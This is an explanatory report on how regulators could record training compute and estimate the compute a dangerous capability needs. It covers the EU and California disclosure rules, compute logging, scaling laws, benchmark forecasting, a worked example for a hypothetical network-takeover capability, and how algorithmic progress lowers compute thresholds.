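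NeurIPS (2026) has since added a similar report, also partly optional, alongside its checklist. Neither conference uses the answers to judge papers. *61. CVPR 2026 Recap*, an attendee's newsletter (mlhonk, 2026), reports that the CVPR survey showed papers that used more GPUs were more likely to be accepted. That is useful to a government deciding whether universities need more chips, but much less useful for setting a compute limit. Because the organisers publish only aggregated results and delete the link between each form and its paper after six months, nobody will be able to look up what the models with the most compute could do.

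### A common accounting standard

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has called for a standard way of accounting for compute in every industry. It draws a comparison with financial accounting, where companies follow shared rules so that investors can compare their accounts. CSET found no equivalent for compute. Many large companies log their compute use in detail, and cloud providers give customers tools for tracking it, but the records differ between companies and sometimes between divisions of the same company. CSET wants standards bodies such as NIST in the United States and the international bodies ISO and IEEE to bring these companies together and agree on a format.

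Much of CSET's case rests on benefits unrelated to danger. A company with good compute accounts can budget better, compare cloud providers and work out its carbon emissions. These benefits give companies their own reasons to adopt a standard, which makes it easier to introduce. The comparison with money is limited, however, because investors trust company accounts partly because auditors check them and courts punish fraud, and a shared format provides neither safeguard.

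Casper and colleagues, who want developers to count everything they spend on the way to a model, describe what an auditor would need. For each activity, the developer would enter:

- what the activity was and why the developer did it
- whether it relied on freely available models or data
- whether its only purpose was to reduce risk
- how the developer arrived at any estimates
- the calculation and the final figure

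The explanations are as useful as the compute totals. For instance, a developer who exempts some work as safety research has to give a reason that someone else can check.

### What companies have to record

Annex XI of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, requires developers of general-purpose models to document the compute used in training (for example, in FLOP), the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. The requirement applies to models above and below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, though the Act exempts many freely licensed open models below it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply, includes a standard form for this information.

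The *Model Documentation Form* is the most detailed official compute record so far. The required precision of each answer depends on who will see it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can get the most exact figures. National authorities get rougher ones, and companies that build products on the model get little information about its training.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
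|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training time | Days and chip-days | A range, such as 1–3 months | Nothing |
| Total parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Training energy | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |
| Compute to run a stated task | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |
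| Model it was built from | Name | Name | Name |

Developers also describe how they measured the compute. The form is far better than a conference checklist, but it has gaps that matter for setting a limit. It has a single entry for training compute, with no breakdown by stage and no error range. It also records total parameters with no separate entry for active ones, so an official who applied the standard formula to an entry for Reflection's Beam would get a compute figure about 21 times too high.

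The entry for training time lets the developer describe which period it measured. For Beam, pretraining would take about 130,000 chip-days, and the reinforcement learning afterwards would take about 290,000 more. A developer that measured only pretraining would omit those 290,000 chip-days.

Developers keep the form and do not normally file it with the AI Office. To get the information, the Office has to request it, state a legal basis and purpose, and ask only for items strictly necessary for its task at the time. The Commission could probably still assemble a table of models by asking many developers.

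American state laws require developers to report less about compute. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as resting on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill in nearly final form, a developer releasing such a model must publish a report with its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Neither list includes the amount of compute, so a reader can infer that training used more than 10²⁶ operations but not how many more.

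From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to change the law's definition of a frontier model, which includes the 10²⁶ figure. To do that well, it would want to know how much compute recent models used and what they could do. The required reports will give it some information about capabilities but none about compute, which will make this duty harder to carry out.

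SB 53 allows developers to put the required information in a model card, the document that many of them already publish to describe a model's uses, tests and limits. Developers choose whether to include compute in a model card, and leading developers often leave it out. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score large developers on what they disclose, found that training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Epoch AI's database fills many of the gaps, but its estimates are least certain for the most secretive developers.

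### Logging everything a company computes

A form filled in after a model is finished relies on someone to remember and decide what went into the model. Dean and Larsen propose capping the share of compute that a company spends on making its models more capable. They would instead have companies log all their compute as they use it. Each entry would record the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time and who was responsible, along with other details that depend on the type of work.

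| Type of work | Further details in the log |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Code and datasets; other jobs and AI agents that this job started |
| Serving customers | Model, number of tokens, whether the company trains on the results |
| Internal use of models | Model, number of tokens, any research jobs that the model launched |
| Monitoring for misuse | Model, number of tokens, which work it was monitoring |

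The company would convert hours on different chips to a common unit, such as H100 equivalents. AI systems and people would then sort the work into what makes models more capable and what does not, and estimate how much compute sat idle. Work that makes models more capable but also serves another purpose goes into the first group. In one example, capabilities research takes 64 per cent of the compute and serving customers 19 per cent. A further 2 per cent serves customers but also produces training data.

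Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish the shares every two weeks, with an estimate of the error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the group that supposedly adds no capabilities. An outside auditor would verify the figures. At first, companies could include the disclosure in the safety framework that SB 53 requires. Later, it should move to documents that carry heavier penalties for false statements, such as financial reports.

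The proposal describes several ways a company could cheat. Executives could lie, staff could conspire without their knowledge, and a company could run work on unlogged chips or mislabel capabilities research. Dean and Larsen do not think the basic method could verify a slowdown in AI development, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to evade it. They argue that additional auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent even then, but this estimate has not yet been tested in practice.

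The logs would also help with compute thresholds, though Dean and Larsen designed them for something else. Because the logs link each job to the jobs it started, an auditor could trace much of the work that led to a model, including experiments and synthetic data, and then apply the law's counting rules. This would be easier if research entries recorded which model the work was for, as well as the code and datasets they already record. Companies would also need to record the speed the chips reached, since chip-hours alone give only an upper limit on FLOP.

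### A checklist for setting limits

None of these records combines a detailed compute count with the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. The checklist below would record both. Its last column shows what an outsider could enter for Beam from Reflection's published figures and leaves the rest for Reflection or whoever tested the model.

| Field | What to enter | Beam |
|---|---|---|
| Compute by stage | FLOP for pretraining, reinforcement learning, other post-training and synthetic data | Pretraining: 3.3 × 10²⁴. Reinforcement learning: 1.9 × 10²³ to 1.9 × 10²⁴. Others: for Reflection to enter |
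| Counting method | Formula and inputs for each stage | 6 FLOP (pretraining) or 8 FLOP (reinforcement learning) × 23.4 billion active parameters × tokens |
| Hardware | Type and number of chips, and days, for each stage | Pretraining: 6,144 GB300s for 21.9 days. Reinforcement learning: about 10,500 chips for four weeks |
| Error range | Lowest and highest plausible total | 3.5 to 5.2 × 10²⁴ for the two stages together |
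| Base model | Name, developer and compute | None |
| Teacher models | Name, developer and compute | Two expert versions of Beam; their compute is in the reinforcement learning figure |
| Work left out | Experiments, abandoned runs and other exempt work | 23 per cent of the chip-time in pretraining did not go into the finished model; the rest is for Reflection to enter |
| Running budget in tests | Tokens per answer, attempts per task and tools | Up to 256,000 tokens per answer in tests during training; the rest is for the tester to enter |
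| Dangerous-capability results | Test, score, tester, date and effort made, including failures | For the tester to enter |

The form breaks compute down by stage because laws and researchers count it differently, and nobody can convert a total from one set of rules to another without knowing what went into it. With the breakdown, a regulator can change the counting rules later without asking every developer to fill in the form again.

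The error range shows whether a more precise estimate is worth the trouble. Beam's range comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning, because the average length of the model's attempts is uncertain. That uncertainty hardly matters for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, unless the missing entries are very large, but if the threshold were 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the regulator would have to ask Reflection for the number of tokens.

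Naming the base and teacher models lets researchers trace the compute that other projects used to train them. Without those names, a small model distilled from a much larger one would seem to show that its capability takes little compute to create from scratch. It may take little compute for anyone who can get the larger model, so researchers need figures for both the small model's training and the larger model's.

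A test result also depends on how much compute is used to run the model, which can vary widely. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, a Beam answer of 256,000 tokens takes at least 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and a hundred attempts would take a hundred times as much. The EU form records the compute needed for a standard task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, but not how much testers used to get a particular result.

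In tests for dangerous capabilities, a model's failures are as informative as its successes, provided that the tester made a serious effort to draw the capability out. Researchers call this effort elicitation. It includes giving the model suitable tools and instructions, and testing a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. A low score after an afternoon of simple questions is weak evidence of what the model could do for a more persistent user. The form should therefore record the elicitation effort as well as the score.

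Developers could make each entry much more informative by also testing copies of the model saved partway through training. If a model can complete a hacking task at the end of training but could not at half the compute, the two results together give a better estimate of the compute required than the final result alone. The estimate would be rough, because a copy saved halfway is usually somewhat weaker than a model that the developer planned to train with half the compute.

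### Objections and replies

Companies treat their compute figures as trade secrets, with some justification, because a competitor who knows a model's compute, parameters and training tokens knows a good deal about how the developer built it. Casper and colleagues add that a regulator holding sensitive information from many companies creates a security risk.

Confidential filing addresses much of this concern. The AI Act's rules on confidentiality and trade secrets cover the EU form. California's law lets developers redact trade secrets from published documents, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. It also sets up a confidential channel for large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models used inside the company. A state could collect compute figures the same way.

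Outside researchers cannot check an estimate if only the regulator has the data. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing compute rounded to the order of magnitude, which would give competitors little that Epoch AI has not already estimated. There is a stronger case for keeping capability results secret, because a public table showing the model trained with the least compute that gave real help with a pathogen would be useful to people who want to cause harm.

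Filling in the compute fields takes large developers little work. A developer that rents $7 million worth of chips for one training run will already have records of how many it used and for how long. Twenty minutes of form-filling is also a small burden for a university group, though finding old records can take longer, and the CVPR organisers made allowances for authors who lacked the time. Testing for dangerous capabilities is more expensive because it needs specialists. It would be unreasonable to demand it for every small model, but a government could test a sample itself.

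False entries are a more serious problem. Some are easy to catch by comparing the fields. Dividing Beam's pretraining compute by its chips and days gives about 13 per cent of the chips' peak speed, which is low but believable given the time lost to restarts. If Reflection had reported a tenth of the compute with the same hardware, the result would have been about 1 per cent, giving an inspector good reason to question it. Halving the true figure would probably go undetected, because real training runs vary by that much. A developer could also understate the hardware, although a company that rents its chips would need the cloud provider to go along with it.

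A form can't reveal a training run that the developer doesn't report. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats verifying both declared and undeclared runs as an open challenge. Penalties would help with both kinds of run. Dean and Larsen expect that if a false disclosure carried real liability, chief executives and boards would check their company's figures much more carefully.

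The hardest gap to close is the models missing from the records. If only developers above a threshold have to report, the register will leave out small models, and researchers who rely on it will tend to overestimate how much compute a capability needs. A limit based on their estimates will then be too high, which is more dangerous than one that is too low. Failed models are missing too, because developers rarely publish them. Without them, researchers may think that a certain amount of compute reliably produces a capability when it does so only for the most skilled teams.

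Governments can partly make up for this by testing small open-weight models, which anyone can download, and by requiring developers to list abandoned runs. They will still miss small models that someone trains privately and never releases. The smallest recorded compute for a capability is therefore only an upper bound on the compute it requires. A register can show that a limit is too high, if a model below the limit passes the test, but not that it is low enough.

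## Estimating how much compute a capability needs

Researchers can estimate a capability's compute requirement by testing models that used different amounts of compute and seeing how much is needed before they begin to succeed. When no model has succeeded yet, they have to extend a trend from weaker models, which is less reliable. Either way, they first have to decide what counts as having the capability, and that decision alone can make the estimate several times larger or smaller.

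### Choosing the target

"Dangerous hacking" is too vague to have a compute requirement. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests working backwards from the harm. A regulator first states how much risk it will accept. It might limit how many percentage points AI may add to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. It then maps the ways a model could contribute to that damage and looks for the level of capability at which the risk becomes unacceptable.

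Some industries set very precise limits of this kind. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can estimate the risks of AI nearly that well, so Koessler and colleagues would use the risk limit only to help choose the capability, and would base most decisions on tests of that capability.

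Suppose a regulator follows these steps and defines the hypothetical capability K as the ability to take control of a simulated company network without human help, using at most $1,000 of computing per attempt. A model passes the test for K if it takes control of at least five of ten networks.

The right pass mark depends on how someone would misuse the model. A criminal who can attack thousands of companies may only need a model that succeeds one time in ten, while an attacker with one target and one chance needs a more reliable model. Because success rates usually rise with compute, a lower pass mark lowers the compute requirement.

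The target should also state how much effort testers put into elicitation, including any post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that models without post-training score close to the best post-trained models on tests of knowledge, but well below them on maths and on following instructions. If testers make little effort, some models that could have passed will fail, and the regulator will overestimate the compute K needs. In this example, specialists spend a month on each model.

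Finally, the regulator has to decide whose compute it wants to know about:

- **The first developer to reach K** may use far more compute than necessary, since leading companies train their models to be good at many things at once. This figure helps to predict when K will arrive.
- **The most efficient developer** sets the compute requirement itself, from which a limit has to start.
- **A less skilled developer** needs more. This figure gives an idea of how many organisations could reach K on their own.

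Published data mostly concern the first kind of developer, because testers concentrate on leading models. The figure a limit needs is usually lower.

### How prediction error falls with compute

The most reliable relationship between compute and performance is the scaling law for loss, a model's average error in predicting text. The standard form comes from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues:

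L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

- **L** is the loss on text that the model did not see in training.
- **N** is the number of parameters, and **D** is the number of training tokens.
- **E** is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Text is partly unpredictable, and no model could always guess the next word of a novel.
- **A/Nᵅ** is the extra error that comes from having a limited number of parameters.
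- **B/Dᵝ** is the extra error that comes from having limited data.

Researchers find E, A, B, α and β by training many small models and fitting the formula to their losses. They can then predict the loss of a much larger model before anyone trains it.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, as described in the section on counting. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can therefore choose a larger model and less data, or the reverse. Hoffmann and colleagues' results suggest that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. With 10²⁵ FLOP, that means a model of about 290 billion parameters trained on 5.8 trillion tokens.

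Ten times as much compute then allows about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens. If α and β were both 0.3, each of the last two terms would shrink by 29 per cent. The next tenfold increase would shrink what was left by another 29 per cent, while E would stay the same. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore lowers loss, but by less than the one before.

Many developers depart from the best ratio because a smaller model trained on more data costs less to run. Training such a model takes more compute than is needed to reach its loss. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) corrects for this by using the formula to calculate each model's loss from its parameters and tokens, then finding the least compute that would give the same loss. Anyone estimating a compute requirement should consider doing the same, since the requirement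 is a minimum.

### Why loss does not settle when a skill appears

Loss is an average over every token in the test text, and most of those tokens have nothing to do with breaking into networks, so a model could become much better at it while its loss barely changed.

Some researchers nevertheless think loss is the best single measure of progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist proposes it as a common measure for AI companies and publishes OpenAI's own figures. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

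The scaling law could estimate the compute a capability needs if the loss at which that capability appears were known, but the formula doesn't link losses to capabilities such as mathematics or hacking. OpenAI learned what a model with a loss of 0.76 could do by building one.

Loss also leaves out everything that a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply from Anthropic's chief science officer, accepts that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but counts this gap as a drawback of basing limits on it. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists the figures for four OpenAI models:

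| Model | Loss | Score on a general capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but very different scores. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but it scores lower than o1 and o3. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

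Loss figures are also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so a reader can compare how fast their losses fall but not the losses themselves. The choice of test text matters even among public models. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models trained on two different collections of text. Switching the loss measurement from web text to computer code changed which collection seemed to give better results on a question-answering test at a given loss.

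The constants in the scaling law depend on the training methods in use when they were estimated. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have predicted far too high a loss for the 2026 models.

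### Sudden jumps in ability

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities. On some tests, models scored no better than chance until they passed a certain size, above which they did well. If dangerous capabilities emerge this way, tests on small models won't help predict them.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that some of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if it completes all of them. If each step succeeds independently with the same probability, the chance of finishing is that probability multiplied by itself ten times:

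| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model whose success rate on each step rises from 50 to 70 per cent has improved a good deal, but someone who saw only complete successes would hardly notice. When the rate on each step rises from 80 to 95 per cent, the score on the whole task goes from 11 to 60 per cent.

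The models in this dispute are now old and small, but the arithmetic still applies. The jumps can still be dangerous. An attacker who completes nine steps but fails the tenth has not taken over the network, so the all-or-nothing score is the right measure of danger. The single-step score is better for forecasting because it starts to change earlier. A regulator testing for K should record both scores.

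Lourie and colleagues cite later work in which some abilities still appeared abruptly when scored in other ways. Du and colleagues proposed in 2024 that certain abilities appear only once a model's loss falls below a particular level. If so, the jumps are real, and a developer would still have to see one happen to learn where that level is.

### Forecasting test scores from compute

In the best-known early forecast, from 2023, OpenAI predicted how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI fitted a curve to smaller models' results and extended it across a thousandfold increase in compute.

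OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which changes more smoothly than the pass rate. On this scale, a small model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts gives a usable number, and one that solves it once in a hundred is visibly better. The logarithm is undefined for a model that never solves the problem. OpenAI also noted that results on individual problems sometimes got worse as models grew, even as the average improved smoothly. Regulators usually care about a specific task, which is harder to forecast than an average over many.

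Owen (2024) found that benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows, flat near the bottom, steep in the middle, and flat near the top. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) highlights Owen's observation that forecasts are hardest before the steep part begins. That is also when a regulator would most want a forecast.

In the same year, Ruan and colleagues linked compute to performance less directly, through a few hidden variables that they inferred from models' scores on different tests. The idea is that a handful of general abilities account for most scores, so a model's results on ordinary tests can help predict its result on a new one.

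Lourie and colleagues later checked how often such forecasts work, using data on 46 tasks from an earlier study. As loss fell, scores improved smoothly enough to predict on only 18 tasks, or 39 per cent. On the others, scores fell as models got better at predicting text, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit, or showed no trend. Small changes to the test could also matter. On one test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used more answer choices and differed in other details.

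Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, are more optimistic. They trained their own models in 130 experiments and skipped loss altogether, fitting accuracy directly to compute:

−log(accuracy) = A/Cᵅ

Here C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each test. The researchers first adjusted scores on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing would score zero. They fitted the formula to training runs of between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, then used it to predict the results of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error over twelve tests was about two percentage points, and the largest error, on school maths problems, was under six. Predicting loss first and then accuracy from loss did worse, because errors in the first step carried over into the second.

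These two studies conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues found that compute predicts scores well when they kept the training recipe nearly constant, chose widely used tests, and fitted the curve without results within five percentage points of chance. Few of those conditions hold for K, because the available models come from different developers with different recipes, and the weaker ones score at or near zero. Krajewski and colleagues' largest run also used only about 4 × 10²² FLOP, 1/250 of the European threshold, and predicting across a factor of 6.7 is much easier than predicting across a factor of a hundred.

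Zhang and colleagues used real models from many developers instead. They collected scores for about 5,000 models, tested about 2,000 more, and looked for the best performance attainable at each level of compute. To avoid relying on a few outliers, they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98 per cent of models should fall below. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve reaches 42 per cent on a test of graduate-level science, 54 per cent on difficult maths problems, and 83 per cent on following instructions.

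This is more useful for setting a limit than an average would be, because it describes the most efficient developers. Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a curve fitted to one period's models still held for the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. On maths, newer models kept scoring above the old curve.

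That stability is encouraging, but the later periods were only three months long, and a limit has to last for years. The study also counts only the compute used to pretrain each base model, so a small model distilled from a far larger one appears to have needed little compute to reach its score. Zhang and colleagues add that an unusual family of models, poorly represented in their data, could score above the curve.

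### Compute, general capability and task length

A single test is useful only for a limited range of models, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100 per cent. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI avoids this problem by combining many tests. Ho and colleagues describe the original method, which assigns each model a capability and each test a difficulty and a steepness. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. They chose the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests.

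Epoch AI scales the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It has since changed the calculation. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that the new version gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

Compute plays no part in the index, so researchers can fairly ask how the two are related. Ho and colleagues used this equation:

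capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The constant b stands for the quality of the developer's methods, and k for how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same. The estimates of k come from three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four models of different sizes that shared a training recipe. The estimates are 0.18 for the first family, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1.

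The small difference between those values has a large effect on forecasts. Suppose the best model tested so far used 10²⁵ FLOP and failed the test for K, and experts judge that K needs a model as far ahead of it as GPT-5 was ahead of GPT-4.5. That gap is 0.56 on the original study's scale. With methods unchanged, compute must grow by a factor of e^(0.56/k). If k is 0.20, the factor is about 16 and the requirement is 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If k is 0.12, the factor is about 100 and the requirement is near 10²⁷ FLOP. The experts' judgement of the gap would add further uncertainty. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to leave it out.

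METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is the length, in human working time, of the software tasks that the model completes half of the time. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months. The time horizon is easier to interpret than an index score, and the two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues' capability scores accounted for about 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. When their index launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon.

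Whitfill and colleagues studied how time horizon changes with training compute within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On a log-log graph, the points for each family lay close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude of compute, and the lines had similar slopes. A single shared slope explained 91 per cent of the remaining variation, and 95 per cent after the correction for models that used more compute than their loss required.

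The evidence is thinner than those percentages suggest, with 30 data points from two families. The researchers inferred many of the time horizons from other tests. They measured the Llama models directly, but less carefully than METR usually does. The uncorrected lines also levelled off at the top, where an estimate for a dangerous capability would normally have to start. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the result decisive.

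*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that the time a task takes people is a good predictor overall of whether models can do it, but a weak one for tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes. A jump in time horizon within that range may therefore not mean what the same jump would mean elsewhere. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measuring the strongest models is also becoming more difficult.

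Neither the index nor the time horizon measures a dangerous capability directly. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model can have a low index score despite being very capable in its own field, and it publishes a separate index for cyber skills. General measures are most useful for comparing a model that has not been tested for K with models that have.

Missing compute figures limit all of this work. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) leaves out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them. In the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, one participant pointed to the same shortage of data for closed models and added that testers cover smaller models less thoroughly. As a result, researchers often have scores but no compute figures for the strongest models, and they lack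 results on newer tests for many models with less compute.

### A worked example

Suppose the regulator finds four models whose developers have disclosed their training compute, and specialists test each one on the ten networks for K.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Networks taken over | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁴ | 0 of 10 | Fails |
| 10²⁵ | 0 of 10 | Fails |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 of 10 | Just reaches the pass mark |
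| 2 × 10²⁶ | 10 of 10 | Passes |

A model passes if it takes control of half the networks, so the central estimate is the compute at which a model would reach that mark. One model took control of exactly half, which puts the estimate at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The regulator can check this figure by ignoring that model and taking the midpoint between the largest model that failed and the smallest that took over all ten networks. Because compute grows by multiplication, the midpoint is the geometric mean, √(10²⁵ × 2 × 10²⁶), or about 4.5 × 10²⁵, which is very close to the central estimate.

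The regulator can use the same two models to set a range. The model at 10²⁵ FLOP never succeeded, and the model at 2 × 10²⁶ never failed. The first estimate is therefore 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range from 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, a factor of 20.

This range runs from the compute of the largest model that failed to that of the model that took over every network, with no stated probability that the true figure lies inside. Four models are too few to calculate that probability with much confidence. The smallest adds almost no information, because a model with more than three times its compute also failed. Only the model at 5 × 10²⁵ indicates where in the range the change from failure to success happens.

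That one result could be well off, because the test used only ten networks. A model with a true success rate anywhere between about 19 and 81 per cent could plausibly score five out of ten. How far this moves the estimate depends on how quickly success rises with compute. If success follows an S-shaped curve that rises from about 4 per cent at 10²⁵ FLOP to 94 per cent at 2 × 10²⁶, luck on the test alone could put the central estimate as low as 2.4 × 10²⁵ or as high as 1.1 × 10²⁶.

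The compute figure might also be wrong. If it were an outside estimate with Epoch AI's highest grade, the true figure could be anywhere from a third of the estimate to three times the estimate, or 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁶. The developer may also have been unusually good or bad at training models for this kind of work. With only one model in the middle, the regulator cannot separate the effect of compute from the effect of the developer's skill.

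The same S-shaped curve shows how much the choice of pass mark matters:

| Pass mark | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 1 network in 10 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 5 in 10 | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| 8 in 10 | 10²⁶ |

From the same four tests, someone worried about a criminal with thousands of targets would thus get an estimate six times lower than someone worried about an attacker with a single chance. But this difference depends on the assumed curve. The four results rule out a much gentler rise, but they fit a sudden jump from no success to complete success around 5 × 10²⁵ even better, and with such a jump the pass mark would hardly affect the estimate.

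Results from more models trained with between 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would improve the estimate most, preferably including several that one developer trained with the same recipe. More networks would reduce the effect of luck. Scores for partial progress would show whether the model at 10²⁵ made no progress or failed at the last step each time. Failure at the last step would be a good reason to suspect that slightly more compute is enough. The regulator would not have to test every available model. Zhang and colleagues recovered nearly the same curves at about 20 per cent of the full testing cost by choosing carefully which models to test.

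### Why a pass gives only an upper bound

The model at 2 × 10²⁶ shows that this much compute is enough for K, but not that K needs it. Its developer may have trained it mainly for other purposes, or made it smaller and trained it on more data than was compute-efficient, so that it would be cheaper to run. The developer might have reached K with half the compute, but nobody trained that model. A pass therefore gives only an upper bound on the compute K needs, and the bound falls each time a model trained with less compute passes.

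The regulator keeps 2 × 10²⁶ as the top of the range even though the model at 5 × 10²⁵ reached the pass mark. A slightly weaker model could have taken over five networks by luck, while the ten successes out of ten at 2 × 10²⁶ leave little doubt. If a longer test confirmed that the five successes reflect the model's real ability, 5 × 10²⁵ would become the top of the range instead of its centre.

Failures do not give a lower bound in the same way. When the model at 10²⁵ failed, the regulator learned that one developer's methods and one team's month of elicitation did not produce K. Another developer might produce K with the same compute. Denain gives examples from ordinary tests, on which newer models such as DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 beat older models that used the same amount of compute. Repeated failures by skilled developers make it less likely that K is possible at 10²⁵, but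 cannot rule it out.

The central estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ is therefore for developers like these four. The most efficient developer would probably need less, but four models are too few to estimate how much less. The regulator should record the date and the $1,000 running budget next to the estimate, since the compute requirement depends on both.

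## How better algorithms lower the compute needed

The regulator's estimate for K, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, describes what was possible when the specialists ran their tests. A year later, somebody will probably be able to build a model that passes them with less compute. Researchers keep finding better ways to design models, train them and choose the data, and each improvement lets a developer get the same ability from fewer operations. The usual name for this is algorithmic progress, although some of it has little to do with algorithms in the narrow sense.

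If the gain is the same every year, the compute requirement falls like this:

requirement after t years = starting requirement / gᵗ

Here g is the yearly efficiency gain. If g is 3, a third of the compute that was needed last year is enough this year. Published estimates of g run from about 3 to about 60, and the choice between them matters enormously for K:

| Yearly gain (g) | After 1 year (FLOP) | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time for a tenfold fall |
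|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²³ | 5 × 10²² | 1 year |
| 60 | 8.3 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10²² | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | Under 7 months |

The last figure in the bottom row is about what a single A100 chip can do in nine days at full speed. Nobody has shown that a gain of 60 could continue for three years, and it seems unlikely. But even at g = 3, the price of a run large enough for K would fall from about $35 million to about $4 million in two years at Heim and Koessler's 2024 rental prices.

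The starting estimate for K ranged from 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of 20. The highest estimate of g is also 20 times the lowest, so after one year, uncertainty about g widens the range as much as uncertainty about the starting point. After two years, it widens the range by a factor of 400. The requirement for K could then be anywhere from 2.8 × 10²¹ to 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of about 8,000.

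Barnett argues that as algorithms improve, a government has to keep lowering its compute threshold, or developers will be able to train dangerous models beneath it. Barnett also notes that as the threshold falls, dangerous training runs start to fit on small clusters that nobody monitors. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, and thinks a government that wants to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well as compute.

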